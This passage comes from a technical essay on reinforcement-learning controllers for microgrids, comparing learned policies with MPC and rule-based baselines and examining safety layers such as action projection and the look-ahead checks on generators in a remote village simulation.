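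The spread of a policy's actions does not solve this. In common versions of PPO, the policy samples its commands from a bell curve whose width is the same in every state. The width shrinks as training settles on good actions, so it reflects how much the algorithm was still exploring and is a poor measure of how well the policy has learned to handle a particular input. SAC can vary the width from state to state, but that variation is also learned from training rewards.

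Engineers can check each input against the training data, or train several policies and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Either method might catch the storm, but neither would catch the blackout in the worked example, where the gauge reads 30% and the expected load is 200 kW. Those values appeared thousands of times in training, and several policies trained on the same battery model would agree on what to do.

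The first visible sign would be the gauge falling slightly too fast. After five minutes it would read about 25.8% instead of the expected 26.5%, because the load is higher and the efficiency lower than in the model. This difference does not show the faded capacity, the gauge error or the early cut-off, and by then the battery has about eight minutes left.

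## Comparing learned controllers with classical ones

A trained policy gives no reliable sign of when its decisions are guesses, so engineers usually judge it against a controller they already trust. They run both controllers on the same equipment, or in the same simulator, and compare cost and constraint violations. Suppose a village's microgrid, under its current control rules, burns 1,000 litres of fuel a day and lets the battery fall below its limit twice a year. There is a case for replacing those rules with a policy that burns 900 litres a day and breaks the limit no more often. Engineers don't have to decide what violation rate would be acceptable in general, because the village already tolerates the current one.

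Researchers often use two references instead of one. *Lifelong Control of Off-grid Microgrid with Model Based Reinforcement Learning* treats a simple rule-based controller as the lower bound on performance and MPC with perfect foresight as the upper bound. A learned policy should land between the two, and its position gives a score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{C_{\text{rules}}-C_{\text{policy}}}{C_{\text{rules}}-C_{\text{MPC}}}$$

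Here $C$ is the total cost over the test. A policy that scores 0 is no better than the rules, and one that scores 1 matches a controller that knows the future. A score above 1 is suspect, since no controller can beat one that knows the future.

Beating a weak baseline is little evidence that a learned controller performs well. Salaorni and colleagues compared their policy with other learned controllers and five fixed rules. Three rules sent 20%, 50% or 80% of the net load to the battery, one never used the battery, and one always used it first. The baselines did not include MPC, so the comparison cannot show how much more money the policy could have saved or earned.

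### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison gives both controllers the same information. If MPC receives tomorrow's actual demand and the learned policy receives only a forecast, part of MPC's lead comes from its better information. *Controlling Microgrids Without External Data* (2023) avoided this problem. It ran 61 simulations, each with data from a real site, and used an MPC with perfect forecasts only as a reference. The controllers being compared had to predict demand and solar output from the previous 48 hours.

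The constraints must match too. A controller that may drain the battery to 5% has about 6% more usable energy than one that must stop at 10%. The comparison must also account for the energy left in the battery at the end. In a one-day test with a 300-dollar bill, a policy that finishes with 300 kWh less in the battery has shifted about 30 dollars of cost to the next day.

Equal tuning is harder to arrange. If a team tries 200 versions of its own policy and one version of MPC, the comparison mostly measures the difference in tuning effort. MPC also has settings to tune, including its horizon, its safety margin on the battery limits and the value assigned to energy still stored when the forecast ends.

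Finally, the test needs data that the policy has not seen, and several random seeds. The seed sets the policy's starting parameters and the random choices made in training, so two runs that differ only in the seed can produce quite different policies. If cost varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of ten runs will look about 3% better than the average run. Many published differences are smaller than that. Picking the best run is legitimate if the choice is based on data separate from the test data, because an operator could do the same before deployment.

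### Rules, MPC and PPO on one microgrid

Halev and colleagues compared all three approaches in detail. Their preprint is undated, but Halev uploaded one of its trained policies, *mcuu-table-2-sibq7r60*, in June 2024, so the work predates the results of 2025 and 2026.

The main test used a microgrid with a battery, no generator and a main-grid connection that never fails. The rules use the cheapest available source first and never plan ahead. The learned policy is PPO with the grid as slack, as described earlier. All three controllers ran the last four months of the year, 2,920 hours, and the rules cost 384,000 dollars. The other costs, in thousands of dollars, were:

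| Condition | MPC, 24-hour forecast | Learned policy, 24-hour forecast | MPC, 7-hour forecast | Learned policy, 7-hour forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 352 | 356 | 361 | 355 |
| 10% forecast noise | 352 | 365 | 359 | 360 |
| Battery efficiency overstated | 364 | 358 | 373 | 359 |
| Battery efficiency understated | 352 | 358 | 361 | 358 |
| Battery efficiency decays | 401 | 372 | 408 | 375 |

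With an error-free 24-hour forecast, the learned policy scores 0.87 on the scale above, but that figure comes from one of the best runs. Across many training settings and forecast lengths, most policies converged to about $359,000, which scores 0.77. The paper describes no separate validation period, so the best run seems to have been chosen using the test months.

The choice of algorithm mattered more than these small differences. DDPG, an alternative to PPO that reuses stored experience, matched the rules but never beat them, whatever settings the researchers tried.

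Forecast noise made the policy worse but barely affected MPC. MPC replans every hour, and the simulated noise is zero for the current hour and grows with the logarithm of the lead time. If the stated 10% scales that noise, a forecast is off by about 7% of the average one hour ahead and 32% at 23 hours ahead. The simulated errors also average out to zero, while real forecasts can be wrong in the same direction all afternoon, for instance when cloud stays longer than expected, and replanning helps less with such errors. With larger noise, the policy got worse after about 60 rounds of training because it had begun to fit the noise.

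### How a policy can beat an "optimal" controller

In the table, the policy cost less than MPC (355 versus 361) with a seven-hour forecast and no errors. This looks impossible, because MPC had the correct battery, prices and demand and solved for the cheapest plan.

Model predictive control (MPC) with a seven-hour horizon finds the cheapest plan for those seven hours only. Suppose grid power costs 10 cents per kWh for the next nine hours and 30 cents after that. MPC's calculation includes only the 10-cent prices and gives no value to energy left in the battery at the end of the horizon. It therefore uses the stored energy now, saving 10 cents per kWh, and has to buy power at 30 cents nine hours later. The learned policy receives the same seven prices, but it trained on 30-day episodes in which a saving ten hours away still counted for about 90% of its value, so it has learned that stored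 energy is usually worth keeping.

MPC's results support the same conclusion. With a seven-hour horizon, its cost fell from 361 to 359 when the researchers added forecast noise. Worse information cannot improve an optimal plan, so the seven-hour plan was not optimal, and some of the noise happened to push it in the right direction. An engineer can fix this by lengthening the horizon, which lowered MPC's cost to 352, or by crediting the energy left in the battery at the end of the window.

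The PPO policy's lead over MPC at seven hours is also smaller than the spread between runs. The average PPO run cost $360,082, only 0.4% less than MPC, and the spread was $2,947.

A policy can beat a supposed optimum for reasons other than a short optimisation horizon. The optimiser may have stopped early with an approximate answer, or used a simpler battery model than the simulator used for scoring. The policy may have broken a limit that the optimiser respected, or finished with an emptier battery. These are the explanations to check before crediting the policy with any insight.

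### Who knew the true battery?

Halev and colleagues conclude that learned controllers outperform classical ones when the model is wrong. The last three rows of the table seem to support this, except for the row with understated efficiency. But the conclusion depends on what information each controller had about the battery.

In python-microgrid, the battery's stated efficiency is set separately from the function that updates its charge, so an experimenter can give a controller an efficiency that differs from the simulated one. In the tests with a biased efficiency, the true value stayed at 0.9 and only the figure given to MPC changed. The policy learned from the simulated battery. Halev's settings file for an error-free run, posted on Hugging Face, has a single entry for the battery's behaviour, which covers both the training and test months. If the other runs followed the same layout, the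 policy trained on eight months of data from the true battery, replayed hundreds of times, while MPC used the wrong efficiency.

MPC also could not correct the number. python-microgrid's *pymgrid.algos.ModelPredictiveControl* lists methods for choosing an action, resetting and running, but none for updating its model from measurements.

MPC was probably also at a disadvantage because it orders exact amounts from the battery and the grid. If it plans for the last of the battery's charge to deliver 85 kWh and only 81 arrive, nothing fills the gap and the simulator records lost load, whereas a real grid connection would have supplied the missing 4 kWh automatically. The policy avoids this problem through the slack formulation. Overstating the efficiency cost MPC an extra 12,000 dollars over 122 days, or about 100 dollars a day. At the simulator's default penalty, 10 kWh of lost load a day would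 account for all of it. The paper does not break the costs down, so this remains a guess, but it would explain why Halev and colleagues found overestimates much more harmful than underestimates.

#### An MPC that measures its battery

Suppose MPC believes the efficiency is 0.95 and sends the battery 100 kWh. It expects the charge to rise by 95 kWh, but the reading rises by 90. Dividing gives the true efficiency:

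$$\hat\eta=\frac{B_{t+1}-B_t}{c}=\frac{90}{100}=0.90$$

In this simulator the charge reading is exact, so one hour of charging would have removed the bias. On real equipment the charge gauge drifts, so the controller would need to compare energy in with energy out over many full cycles. If 100 kWh in gives 81 kWh back, the one-way efficiency is the square root of 0.81, again 0.90.

The same correction would solve most of the problem caused by the decaying battery. The battery's efficiency falls by a fraction of $4.2\times10^{-5}$ every hour, which is also the default in the simulator's *DecayTransitionModel*. If the decay starts with the test, the efficiency drops from 0.90 to about 0.80 in four months. An MPC that keeps assuming 0.90 overestimates the efficiency by three percentage points after about 34 days, which is the error at which the policy began to outperform the MPC in the biased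 tests. An MPC that updated its estimate once a day would be wrong by about a tenth of a point.

This decay is also oddly fast for a model of ageing, since it would take the battery to 0.62 within a year.

When storage efficiency fell with the number of charging cycles instead of with time, the learned policy beat MPC again but only matched the fixed rules. MPC did worse the further ahead it planned, probably because longer plans contain more storage trades and each trade relied on the wrong efficiency.

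#### An MPC that plans for a range

A robust MPC assumes a range for the efficiency, say 0.80 to 0.95, instead of learning it, and chooses a plan that works for every value in that range. For a battery that has to cover a shortage, this mostly means planning with the low end.

Halev and colleagues' results suggest that MPC would have beaten the policy with a cautious estimate. The policy beat MPC only when MPC assumed a figure of 0.93 or higher, or 0.67 or lower. An MPC that assumed 0.80, ten points too low, would still have cost less than the policy. Entering a cautious number is an easy way to make MPC more robust.

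In June 2026, Scaccia and colleagues compared two formulations of a robust microgrid schedule in which battery efficiencies are uncertain, along with demand, solar output and prices. Their method, local reduction, searches for the locally worst combinations of these values and plans against them. It needs more computation than ordinary MPC and, like robust training, protects only against errors inside the stated ranges.

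#### The missing half of the experiment

To test whether a learned policy copes better than MPC with a wrong model, researchers should give both the same error. They would train the policy in a simulator with a battery efficiency of 0.95 and test it on a battery with an efficiency of 0.90. A policy that had learned its simulator perfectly would then make the same bad trades as MPC. Researchers could correct MPC by changing one number, but they would have to retrain the policy or let it learn in service.

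*Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance* proposes a framework with two parts. A classifier learns to recognise situations that would be unlikely on the real system, and the training reward discourages actions that lead to them. A second network, trained on recorded operating data, cleans the sensor readings before they reach the policy. The paper tests the framework on a microgrid with solar panels, a load and a battery, using three efficiency conditions and ten random seeds.

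The result of Halev and colleagues is real but narrower than its headline suggests. A policy trained at length on the true battery can beat an MPC controller that uses the wrong efficiency figure and is not allowed to revise it. In the field, an operator with an exact copy of the battery to train on would also know its efficiency and could give that figure to the MPC controller.

The policy was also at a disadvantage, because MPC received forecasts of demand and solar output while the policy received only the current net load, the battery's charge and the prices. With equal information, the policy might have closed some of the remaining gap in the error-free test.

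### Where the learned policy cost nearly four times as much

Halev and colleagues also trained policies on ten other simulated microgrids, without tuning them separately for each one. The table gives costs as a multiple of the cost of MPC with a perfect 24-hour forecast.

| Type of microgrid | Scenarios | Learned policy | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable grid, no generator | 4, 6 | 1.02, 1.01 | 1.01, 1.00 |
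| Islanded, with generator | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 1.05, 1.03, 1.03, 1.07 | 16.60, 16.65, 16.65, 16.60 |
| Unreliable grid and generator | 1, 8, 9 | 1.99, 3.38, 1.36 | 1.00, 1.12, 1.02 |
| Reliable grid and generator | 10 | 3.86 | 1.15 |

The policy did worst in the four scenarios where the microgrid had both a grid connection and a generator, and the simple rules beat it in all of them. Scenario 10 is the most instructive, because the right answer was easy. Forcing the generator to stay on worked badly, and the researchers concluded that a good policy would run it rarely if at all. Leaving it off would have reduced the problem to one that PPO had already nearly solved, but with the on-off decision included, the policy spent almost four times as much as MPC.

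The islanded microgrids show the opposite pattern, and I would not read it as a triumph for learning.

Penalties for lost load or surplus generation probably make up most of the rules' cost, because a fuel bill cannot plausibly be 16 times the optimum. No utility would keep rules that left a village short of power that often. The rules that Nekoei and colleagues took from industry, which always keep one generator running, would have been a stronger baseline.

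### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

Forecast errors hurt MPC far more in *Learning a local trading strategy* (2024) than in the study by Halev and colleagues. The trading study simulated a grid-scale battery and solar farm that trades at local market prices, across several locations, seasons and solar sizes. The learned policy earned about 61% of the near-optimal profit on average and beat both fixed rules and MPC in most settings. MPC did badly wherever prices were hard to predict.

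The two findings are compatible. Most of a microgrid's bill is for electricity it has to buy anyway, and the rules and perfect MPC differed by only 8% in Halev and colleagues' test, whereas a trader's income depends entirely on predicting prices. The trading study also ignored battery wear, which biases its results toward whichever controller trades the most.

A doctoral thesis by Nejati Amiri (2026) compares a learned policy with MPC on battery life and on a resilience index whose best value is 1. The policy extended the battery's expected life from 14.4 to 15.9 years by charging and discharging more smoothly. It scored 0.996 on resilience against 0.999 for MPC, so its shortfall from a perfect score was four times as large. If the index measured the share of hours with full supply, the policy would leave customers short for about 35 hours a year and MPC for about nine. Across 4,000 simulated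 runs under varied conditions, the policy averaged 0.992 on the resilience index.

The thesis also reports that each decision takes the policy 5,000 times less computation than MPC. This matters on a cheap on-site processor or when one computer runs hundreds of microgrids, but less for a single site that decides once an hour, because MPC has plenty of time there. Over the controller's lifetime, the saving falls to a factor of almost three, presumably because training uses so much computation.

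Some recent designs build MPC into the learned controller. *Approximate Model Predictive Control for Microgrid Energy Management via Imitation Learning* (2025) trains a network to copy the decisions of an MPC, with noise added so that it can recover from small deviations. The copy performed about as well as the original in 10% of the computing time. *MPC-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Scheduling of Microgrid with Uncertainty* (Zhang and Kong, 2026) feeds MPC's results to a reinforcement learning policy as extra inputs. Both approaches can work well, but MPC is no longer an independent check on the learned controller. If MPC's battery model is wrong, the learned controller inherits the error, and the two will agree even though both are wrong.

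Test designs have improved in that some recent studies compare several controllers with an idealized reference. *Methods for Mitigating Uncertainty in Real-Time Operations of a Connected Microgrid* (2024) compares rules, two kinds of MPC and a learned policy on data from a real island, with a perfect-forecast controller as a separate reference. Burgaud (2026) similarly compares five online controllers for an electric vehicle charging station with a 510 kWh battery against an optimum computed offline under ideal assumptions.

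### Failures too rare to compare

Model predictive control (MPC) with perfect forecasts needs no reserve, because it can run the battery down to its limit at the exact minute the wind returns. It is therefore a useful benchmark for a learned controller's cost but not for its safety. A learned controller whose cost is within 1% of this benchmark may also have safety margins nearly as thin.

The costs in Halev and colleagues' main test also leave out the value of backup power, because the main grid never fails in that test. Under the rules, the battery spent most hours at its minimum charge, while under MPC and policies with longer forecasts it spent much of the time mostly full. If the grid had failed, MPC and those policies would usually have had hours of backup, and the rules almost none.

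The researchers also tested which inputs each policy relied on by replacing one input at a time with random numbers. The 24-hour policy relied on the battery's charge, but the seven-hour policy, which had the lowest cost of any learned policy in the main test, did not. Ignoring the charge reading is harmless on a reliable grid but would be alarming in an islanded village.

Even long field tests may not show which controller causes fewer blackouts. Suppose one controller blacks out a village once in 1,000 days and another once in 2,000 days. Engineers would need to run each controller for about 47,000 days, or 129 years, to have an 80% chance of telling them apart at 95% confidence. A simulator can cover that much operation overnight, but only with the kinds of failure that someone has built into it.

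Engineers can learn more from a shorter test by comparing how close each controller comes to an outage. For each hour, they can calculate how many minutes the battery could carry the load alone, then count the hours when that is less than the time a generator needs to start. If a learned policy has 40 such hours and a rule-based controller has two, the difference may not show up in cost for years. The count still depends on the battery model. In the earlier example of five modest errors, a reserve modeled at 28.5 minutes lasted 13.

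## Safety layers that check each action

Counting near misses shows how often a policy lets the reserve run too low, but it doesn't stop the policy from doing so. To prevent unsafe actions, engineers can penalise them during training or use a safety layer to check every action in service. A penalty applies only during training, so it can't block a bad command to the battery once the controller is running. A safety layer can, but it needs a model of the equipment to work out which commands are unsafe, and that model can be wrong.

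### Penalties that adjust themselves during training

Lagrangian methods are a common form of constrained training, the alternative to setting the price of lost load by hand. They solve

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ is the expected amount of violation (for example, kilowatt-hours of lost load per day), and $d$ is the most that the designer will accept. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of each unit of violation. Nekoei and colleagues trained one version of their village controller this way and updated the multiplier after each simulated day:

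$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\bar c-d)\big)$$

where $\bar c$ is the day's average violation and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. They used one multiplier for imbalances between supply and demand and another for generator overload.

Suppose the limit is 1 kWh of lost load a day, $\eta$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ starts at zero. A day with 9 kWh of lost load raises $\lambda$ to 4, a second day with 5 kWh raises it to 6, and a third with 3 kWh raises it to 7. If the policy then loses no load, $\lambda$ falls by only 0.5 a day. For a week or so $\lambda$ may be higher than necessary, and the policy burns extra fuel to stay well below the limit. Once $\lambda$ has fallen far enough, risky actions earn more reward than safe ones again, and the lost load returns.

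Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained these swings with control theory. The update adds up past violations, as the integral term in secondary control does with frequency errors, and it overshoots. They damped the swings by adding terms for the current violation and its rate of change. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that methods that reuse stored experience, as SAC does, still oscillate frequently and repeatedly try policies with both high reward and high risk. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the oscillation with a more elaborate controller for the multiplier, which its developers have tested only in simulation.

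Even a perfectly tuned multiplier limits only an average. A policy that serves every customer on 364 days and loses 365 kWh on the remaining day exactly meets a limit of 1 kWh a day. At the village's average demand, losing 365 kWh means a blackout of more than an hour. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control*, call this a fatal flaw, because any single state may be unsafe as long as the expected value stays within the limit. Some researchers instead limit the worst few percent of outcomes, which helps, but those outcomes still come from the simulator.

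### Replacing an action with the closest permitted one

A safety layer can give the policy a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or overwrite a bad choice afterwards (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). A list suits on-off decisions, and trimming the chosen value to a permitted range suits quantities such as power. *Reference-Free Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Friendly Tie-Line Power Shaping* (2026) uses both in an industrial microgrid with steelmaking equipment. Its layer removes production steps from the list if they would break the order of the process or interrupt a batch, and trims storage commands to what the storage unit's power rating and stored energy allow.

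Yu and colleagues found that the most popular safety layer in power-system research is action projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write it as

$$\Phi(x,u)=\arg\min_{\tilde u}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert\tilde u-u\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x,\tilde u)\le 0$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the policy's command, $\tilde u$ is a candidate replacement and $s$ collects the limits. A command that already meets the limits passes through unchanged.

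The village battery described at the start holds 672 kWh, loses 5% of the energy in each direction and must stay above 10% charge in normal use. At 11% charge it has 6.72 kWh to spare, of which 6.38 kWh would reach customers, enough to supply 383 kW for one minute. If the policy commands 300 kW, the layer passes the command on, but it reduces a command of 500 kW to 383 kW.

With several machines, the layer adjusts all their commands together. Suppose demand exceeds wind power by 300 kW, and the policy commands 200 kW from the battery and 150 kW from a generator, 50 kW too much. The closest pair to that command that adds up to 300 kW takes 25 kW off each, giving 175 and 125 kW. If the battery can deliver only 150 kW, the closest pair is 150 kW from each. The layer measures closeness in kilowatts, so the result may not be the cheapest permitted action or the one that leaves the most reserve.

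A layer that looks only one minute ahead can also permit an action that leaves no safe action afterward. After a minute at 383 kW, the battery is at its limit and is not allowed to deliver any more power. If the village's only running generator has just begun to cool down, no permitted action can serve the load. Markgraf and colleagues therefore count an action as safe only if some sequence of later actions can keep the system within its limits from then on. To find the states to avoid, Könighofer and colleagues start with the states that break a limit. They then add every state from which the surroundings could force the system into the set, whatever the controller does, and repeat this step until the set stops growing.

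Projection makes learning harder because many commands have the same result. At 11% charge, commands of 400, 500 and 600 kW all become 383 kW and earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn from the reward that 400 was nearly right. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. They found that it does more harm when the projection is built into the policy than when it is treated as part of the simulated equipment. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the correction. At 0.1 per kilowatt, the penalty would be 1.7 for the 400 kW command and 21.7 for the 600 kW command.

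A wrong model can make a safety layer change an action in the wrong direction, which is worse than correcting it too little. Some layers calculate the correction by passing the slope of a learned safety score through a one-step model of the equipment. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), errors in that model can make the correction point in an inconsistent direction. On a grid, for example, a layer whose model treats every disturbance as low voltage would disconnect customers during an overvoltage like the Iberian one and push the voltage higher. The paper's alternative scores each action directly, without the one-step model, so it is less sensitive to such errors. However, uncertainty from the randomised simulators used in training still affects it.

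### One layer for a house that may lose the grid

*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022) applies the backward calculation to a simulated house with solar panels, a grid connection and two batteries. The house must be able to run islanded for an hour at any time. The calculation starts at the end of that hour, when any charge within the batteries' limits is acceptable. It then works back one minute at a time, finding the charges that could lead to an acceptable charge a minute later, given the forecast load and the batteries' power limits. After sixty steps, it gives the charges that are safe now.

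Each battery must stay between 0.34 and 6.54 kWh and is 98% efficient both charging and discharging. If the house needs 2 kW throughout the hour, the two batteries must together hold about 2.7 kWh, which is the 0.7 kWh they must always keep plus slightly more than 2 kWh for the load. If the solar panels instead produce 3 kW more than the house uses, the batteries need about 2.9 kWh of free space, because the model cannot discard solar power.

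The layer then projects each command of a PPO policy onto the actions that lead to a safe charge. The projection took 0.02 seconds on average and 0.23 seconds at most, well within the one-minute step. For comparison, the researchers trained a second policy with a penalty for breaking the islanding rule but no layer to enforce it. They also ran the first policy with the islanding check switched off. The table shows results over 50 simulated days. A shortfall means the batteries held less energy than a one-hour outage would have required.

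| Islanding rule in training | Islanding rule in service | Largest shortfall | Mean cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer enforces it | Layer enforces it | 0.00000006 kWh | 122.69 |
| Layer enforces it | No check | 0.40 kWh | 121.39 |
| Penalty only | No check | 0.67 kWh | 114.34 |

The tiny shortfall in the first row comes from the solver's numerical tolerance. Guaranteeing an hour of backup raised costs by 7% compared with the penalty-trained policy, a plausible price for that protection.

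Yu and colleagues suggest that a well-trained policy no longer needs its safety layer if training penalized it for each correction. Eichelbeck and colleagues did penalize corrections (middle row), but the policy still fell short by up to 0.40 kWh when they removed the check. It had learned to act more safely than the policy in the third row, but not to meet the requirement every time.

Eichelbeck and colleagues call their controller provably safe, but the proof depends on the model. They note that the layer's model can be much simpler than reality as long as it allows every behaviour the real system can show. Their forecasts include error ranges, and the layer plans with the low end of the forecast supply. This guards against shortages, but on a sunny day it underestimates the surplus that the batteries would have to absorb. Their battery equation uses a fixed efficiency of 98%, with no error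 range. If the true discharge efficiency were 95%, the batteries in the 2 kW example would reach their lower limit after about 58 minutes instead of 60.

### Nested checks for a remote village

Diesel generators are harder to fit into a single projection. A generator is either on or off, takes minutes to change state, and has limits that depend on what it did earlier. Nekoei and colleagues, from Montreal research institutes and the research institute of the utility Hydro-Québec, therefore divided the checks among several controllers, each of which enforces only the rules for its own equipment.

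| Controller | Rules it enforces |
|---|---|
| Each generator | 3-minute warm-up at 100 kW; at least 30 minutes of running; 5-minute cool-down; output of 120–400 kW, or 440 kW in an emergency; 48-hour average of at most 70% of 400 kW |
| Battery | Charge of 10–90%, or down to 5% in an emergency; at most 600 kW |
| Wind turbine | None |
| Generator pair | The second generator runs only if the first does; one start or stop at a time; both carry an equal share of their ratings |
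| Whole microgrid | Supply equals demand every minute; no action that leads to an unavoidable shortage |

The rule about the order of the generators lets the utility's current rule-based system take over if necessary. The 48-hour limit comes from an international standard for generator sets.

Each controller has its own digital twin, which it uses to predict how the equipment will respond to a command. The twin of a higher controller contains copies of the twins and checks below it. If the microgrid controller evaluates a 420 kW command for one generator in normal operation, its twin predicts that the generator's own check will reduce it to 400 kW. The number of copies could grow quickly in a system with many levels, but the village has only three.

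Each minute, the microgrid controller sets whatever the policy's generator and battery commands don't specify. It accepts the battery command if it can, uses wind next, and has the generators cover what remains. If supply still doesn't match demand, it changes the battery command. Finally, it recalculates the generators' output, this time with their emergency reserve available.

Nekoei and colleagues cite the house controller as evidence that a single layer for all constraints is difficult to design. Their own design makes each rule short enough for an engineer to read and check separately, which is an advantage for a utility. Unlike projection, however, it may not choose the closest permitted action, because the controllers apply their rules in a fixed order. Engineers also write each check by hand, so the guarantee depends on every check being correct. Eichelbeck and colleagues compute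 the safe charges from a model with a general method, but their house has no generators, so nobody has compared the two designs on the same problem.

### A generator stop that fails the check

The most complicated check concerns shortages that no later action could prevent. If the policy stops the only running generator, that generator needs eight minutes to cool down and warm up again. The second generator can't take over, because it may run only when the first does. In the meantime, the village depends on wind, the battery and the 100 kW that the first generator delivers while warming up.

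Before passing on a command, the layer therefore simulates the next nine minutes, assuming that it will order a generator start in every minute after the first. Nine minutes is enough here because both generators can be back in service by then. Even at their 48-hour average limit, they supply 560 kW together, more than the record demand of 540 kW. Malik's layer, which checks switching actions on larger grids, looks only one step ahead.

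The layer runs this simulation twice, and neither run relies on a forecast. In the worst-case scenario, the battery receives a command to discharge at full power, while demand climbs towards its record high and wind falls towards its record low, each at its fastest recorded rate. The machines may use their emergency reserves in this scenario. In the constant scenario, wind and demand stay as they are, but the machines may not use those reserves. If either simulation ends in a shortage, the layer moves the command one step towards safety, from "stop" to "do nothing" or from "do nothing" to "start".

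Suppose the village needs 300 kW, the wind supplies 320 kW and the battery is at 11%. One generator is running at its minimum of 120 kW and burning 40 litres an hour, and the policy commands it to stop. Nekoei and colleagues do not publish the record rates of change in demand and wind, so this example assumes that demand can rise by 20 kW a minute and wind can fall by 40 kW a minute.

The stop passes the constant scenario, because the wind alone covers the load. In the worst case, the battery takes priority over the wind, so it has to carry the whole village:

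| Minute after the stop | Demand | Generator output | Needed from battery | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 320 rising to 400 kW | 0 kW | 30.0 kWh | 30.0 kWh |
| 6 | 420 kW | 100 kW | 5.3 kWh | 35.3 kWh |
| 7 | 440 kW | 100 kW | 5.7 kWh | 41.0 kWh |
| 8 | 460 kW | 100 kW | 6.0 kWh | 47.0 kWh |

The battery can deliver 38.3 kWh between 11% charge and the emergency limit of 5%, so it reaches that limit halfway through the seventh minute. By then the wind has fallen to 40 kW and the village is 300 kW short. The layer replaces "stop" with "do nothing", which passes both simulations because the running generator can go up to 440 kW and the second can start.

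The policy can propose the stop again a minute later. The battery needs a charge of at least 12.4% to cover the worst case. If the policy charges the battery with the surplus wind and generator power, the battery reaches that level in about five minutes, and the delay uses a little over three extra litres of fuel. Caution wastes little fuel in this case because the layer's model of the battery is correct.

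### Results in the village simulation

Nekoei and colleagues trained SAC policies for 100,000 one-minute steps, or about 69 simulated days, with 10 random seeds and three weights for battery wear. They tested each policy on the same 100 days. On average, the policies burned 24% less fuel than the rules that utilities already use, with similar battery wear, and the researchers found no constraint violations. They didn't compare the policies with MPC, which could use the same safety layer, so the results don't show how much of the saving needs a learned policy.

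The controller's efficiency does not come from the safety layer. With the layer in place, a controller that picked commands at random also stayed within the limits, but it performed poorly. The industry rules performed steadily even without the look-ahead check, because they always keep one generator on and so never face the eight-minute gap.

The researchers also trained SAC without the look-ahead check, penalising it for shortages instead. This version burned more fuel than the policy with the check, wore the battery slightly more and still caused occasional shortages. The Lagrangian version avoided shortages but also burned more fuel than the policy with the check. Nekoei and colleagues think large penalties made the policy without the check too cautious, so penalising shortages may use more fuel than checking actions and give less protection.

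In another test they trained a policy with the layer and penalised it whenever the look-ahead check changed a command. It did worse than a policy that used the layer without a penalty, and it kept the generators on longer. This seems to conflict with the usual advice to use such a penalty against action aliasing. One likely reason is that a start-stop command has only three values, so the penalty can't reflect how close a wrong command was to the right one. The researchers suggest that the layer's interventions are also hard for the policy to predict.

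The policies probably trained on some of the 100 test days. Each training episode began at a random time in the single year of data, and the researchers do not state in the paper or its appendix that they excluded the test days. If they didn't, about 19 of the 69 training days would have started on a test day. This probably inflates the fuel saving a little, because the industry rules were not trained. Eichelbeck and colleagues, by contrast, drew their evaluation days separately from their training days.

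The overlap matters more for the record rates of change. The layer's records probably come from the same year as the test, in which case no test day could contain a faster ramp than the layer allows for. The absence of violations would then show that the checks work as written, but it would provide no evidence of how the layer would perform during a faster ramp.

### The conditions behind the guarantee

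Nekoei and colleagues' guarantee depends on both correct checks and accurate digital twins. Könighofer and colleagues warn that no such layer can protect against something that matters for safety if its model leaves it out. For the village, accuracy means that the layer reads the equipment's true state, that its equations match the machines, and that demand and wind stay within their historical extremes.

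The researchers consider their twins' exact readings realistic because precise sensors exist. That is reasonable for a generator's output or running time, but not for a battery's charge, given the gauge errors described earlier. Suppose the gauge reads 13% and the true charge is 11%. The layer allows the stop in the example above, although the battery doesn't have enough charge for the worst case. A blackout follows only if the wind also drops and the village's demand rises, so the error might go unnoticed for years even though the safety guarantee doesn't hold.

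The equipment models were also exact, because the simulated battery obeyed the same equations as its twin. If a weak cell makes the real battery disconnect at 18% on a cold night, a layer that assumes it can discharge to 5% will approve generator stops that it should block. The generator model has a similar gap, with four states (off, warming up, on and cooling down) but none for a failed start. The look-ahead check relies on the generator starting when it receives the command, but a diesel engine that has stood in the cold sometimes fails to start.

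The assumption about historical extremes is a smaller risk for wind than for demand. The worst-case simulation already has the battery carry the whole village, which mostly covers a sudden loss of the turbine but not a sudden rise in demand. Suppose the battery is at 13%, the layer allows the generator to stop, and a storm then shuts down the turbine just as electric heating raises demand from 300 to 450 kW. The battery runs out after about 7.3 minutes, 40 seconds before the generator is ready. New equipment can also push demand past its record. If heat pumps raise the village's peak to 690 kW, as in the earlier example, the battery can't carry the load at any charge because it is rated at only 600 kW.

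An operator also needs a plan for when the conditions don't hold. Könighofer and colleagues note that no layer can choose a safe action when none exists, and that designers must then define a fallback. The village layer starts a generator as a last resort. If the battery is already too low for that to help, the only choice left is to cut off some customers, which the layer cannot do. A safety layer has also failed on real equipment, in a case described with the other field tests.

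### What conservative bounds cost

The December 2025 preprint by Nekoei and colleagues did not discuss imperfect twins. The 2026 version adds that when a twin is imperfect, the checks can use conservative bounds or worst-case assumptions, as the look-ahead check already does. This is sound in principle, and engineers have long planned this way. But the look-ahead check applies such bounds only to demand, wind and the policy's future battery commands. The study did not test bounds on the battery's charge, capacity or cut-off, so it does not show how much they would affect performance.

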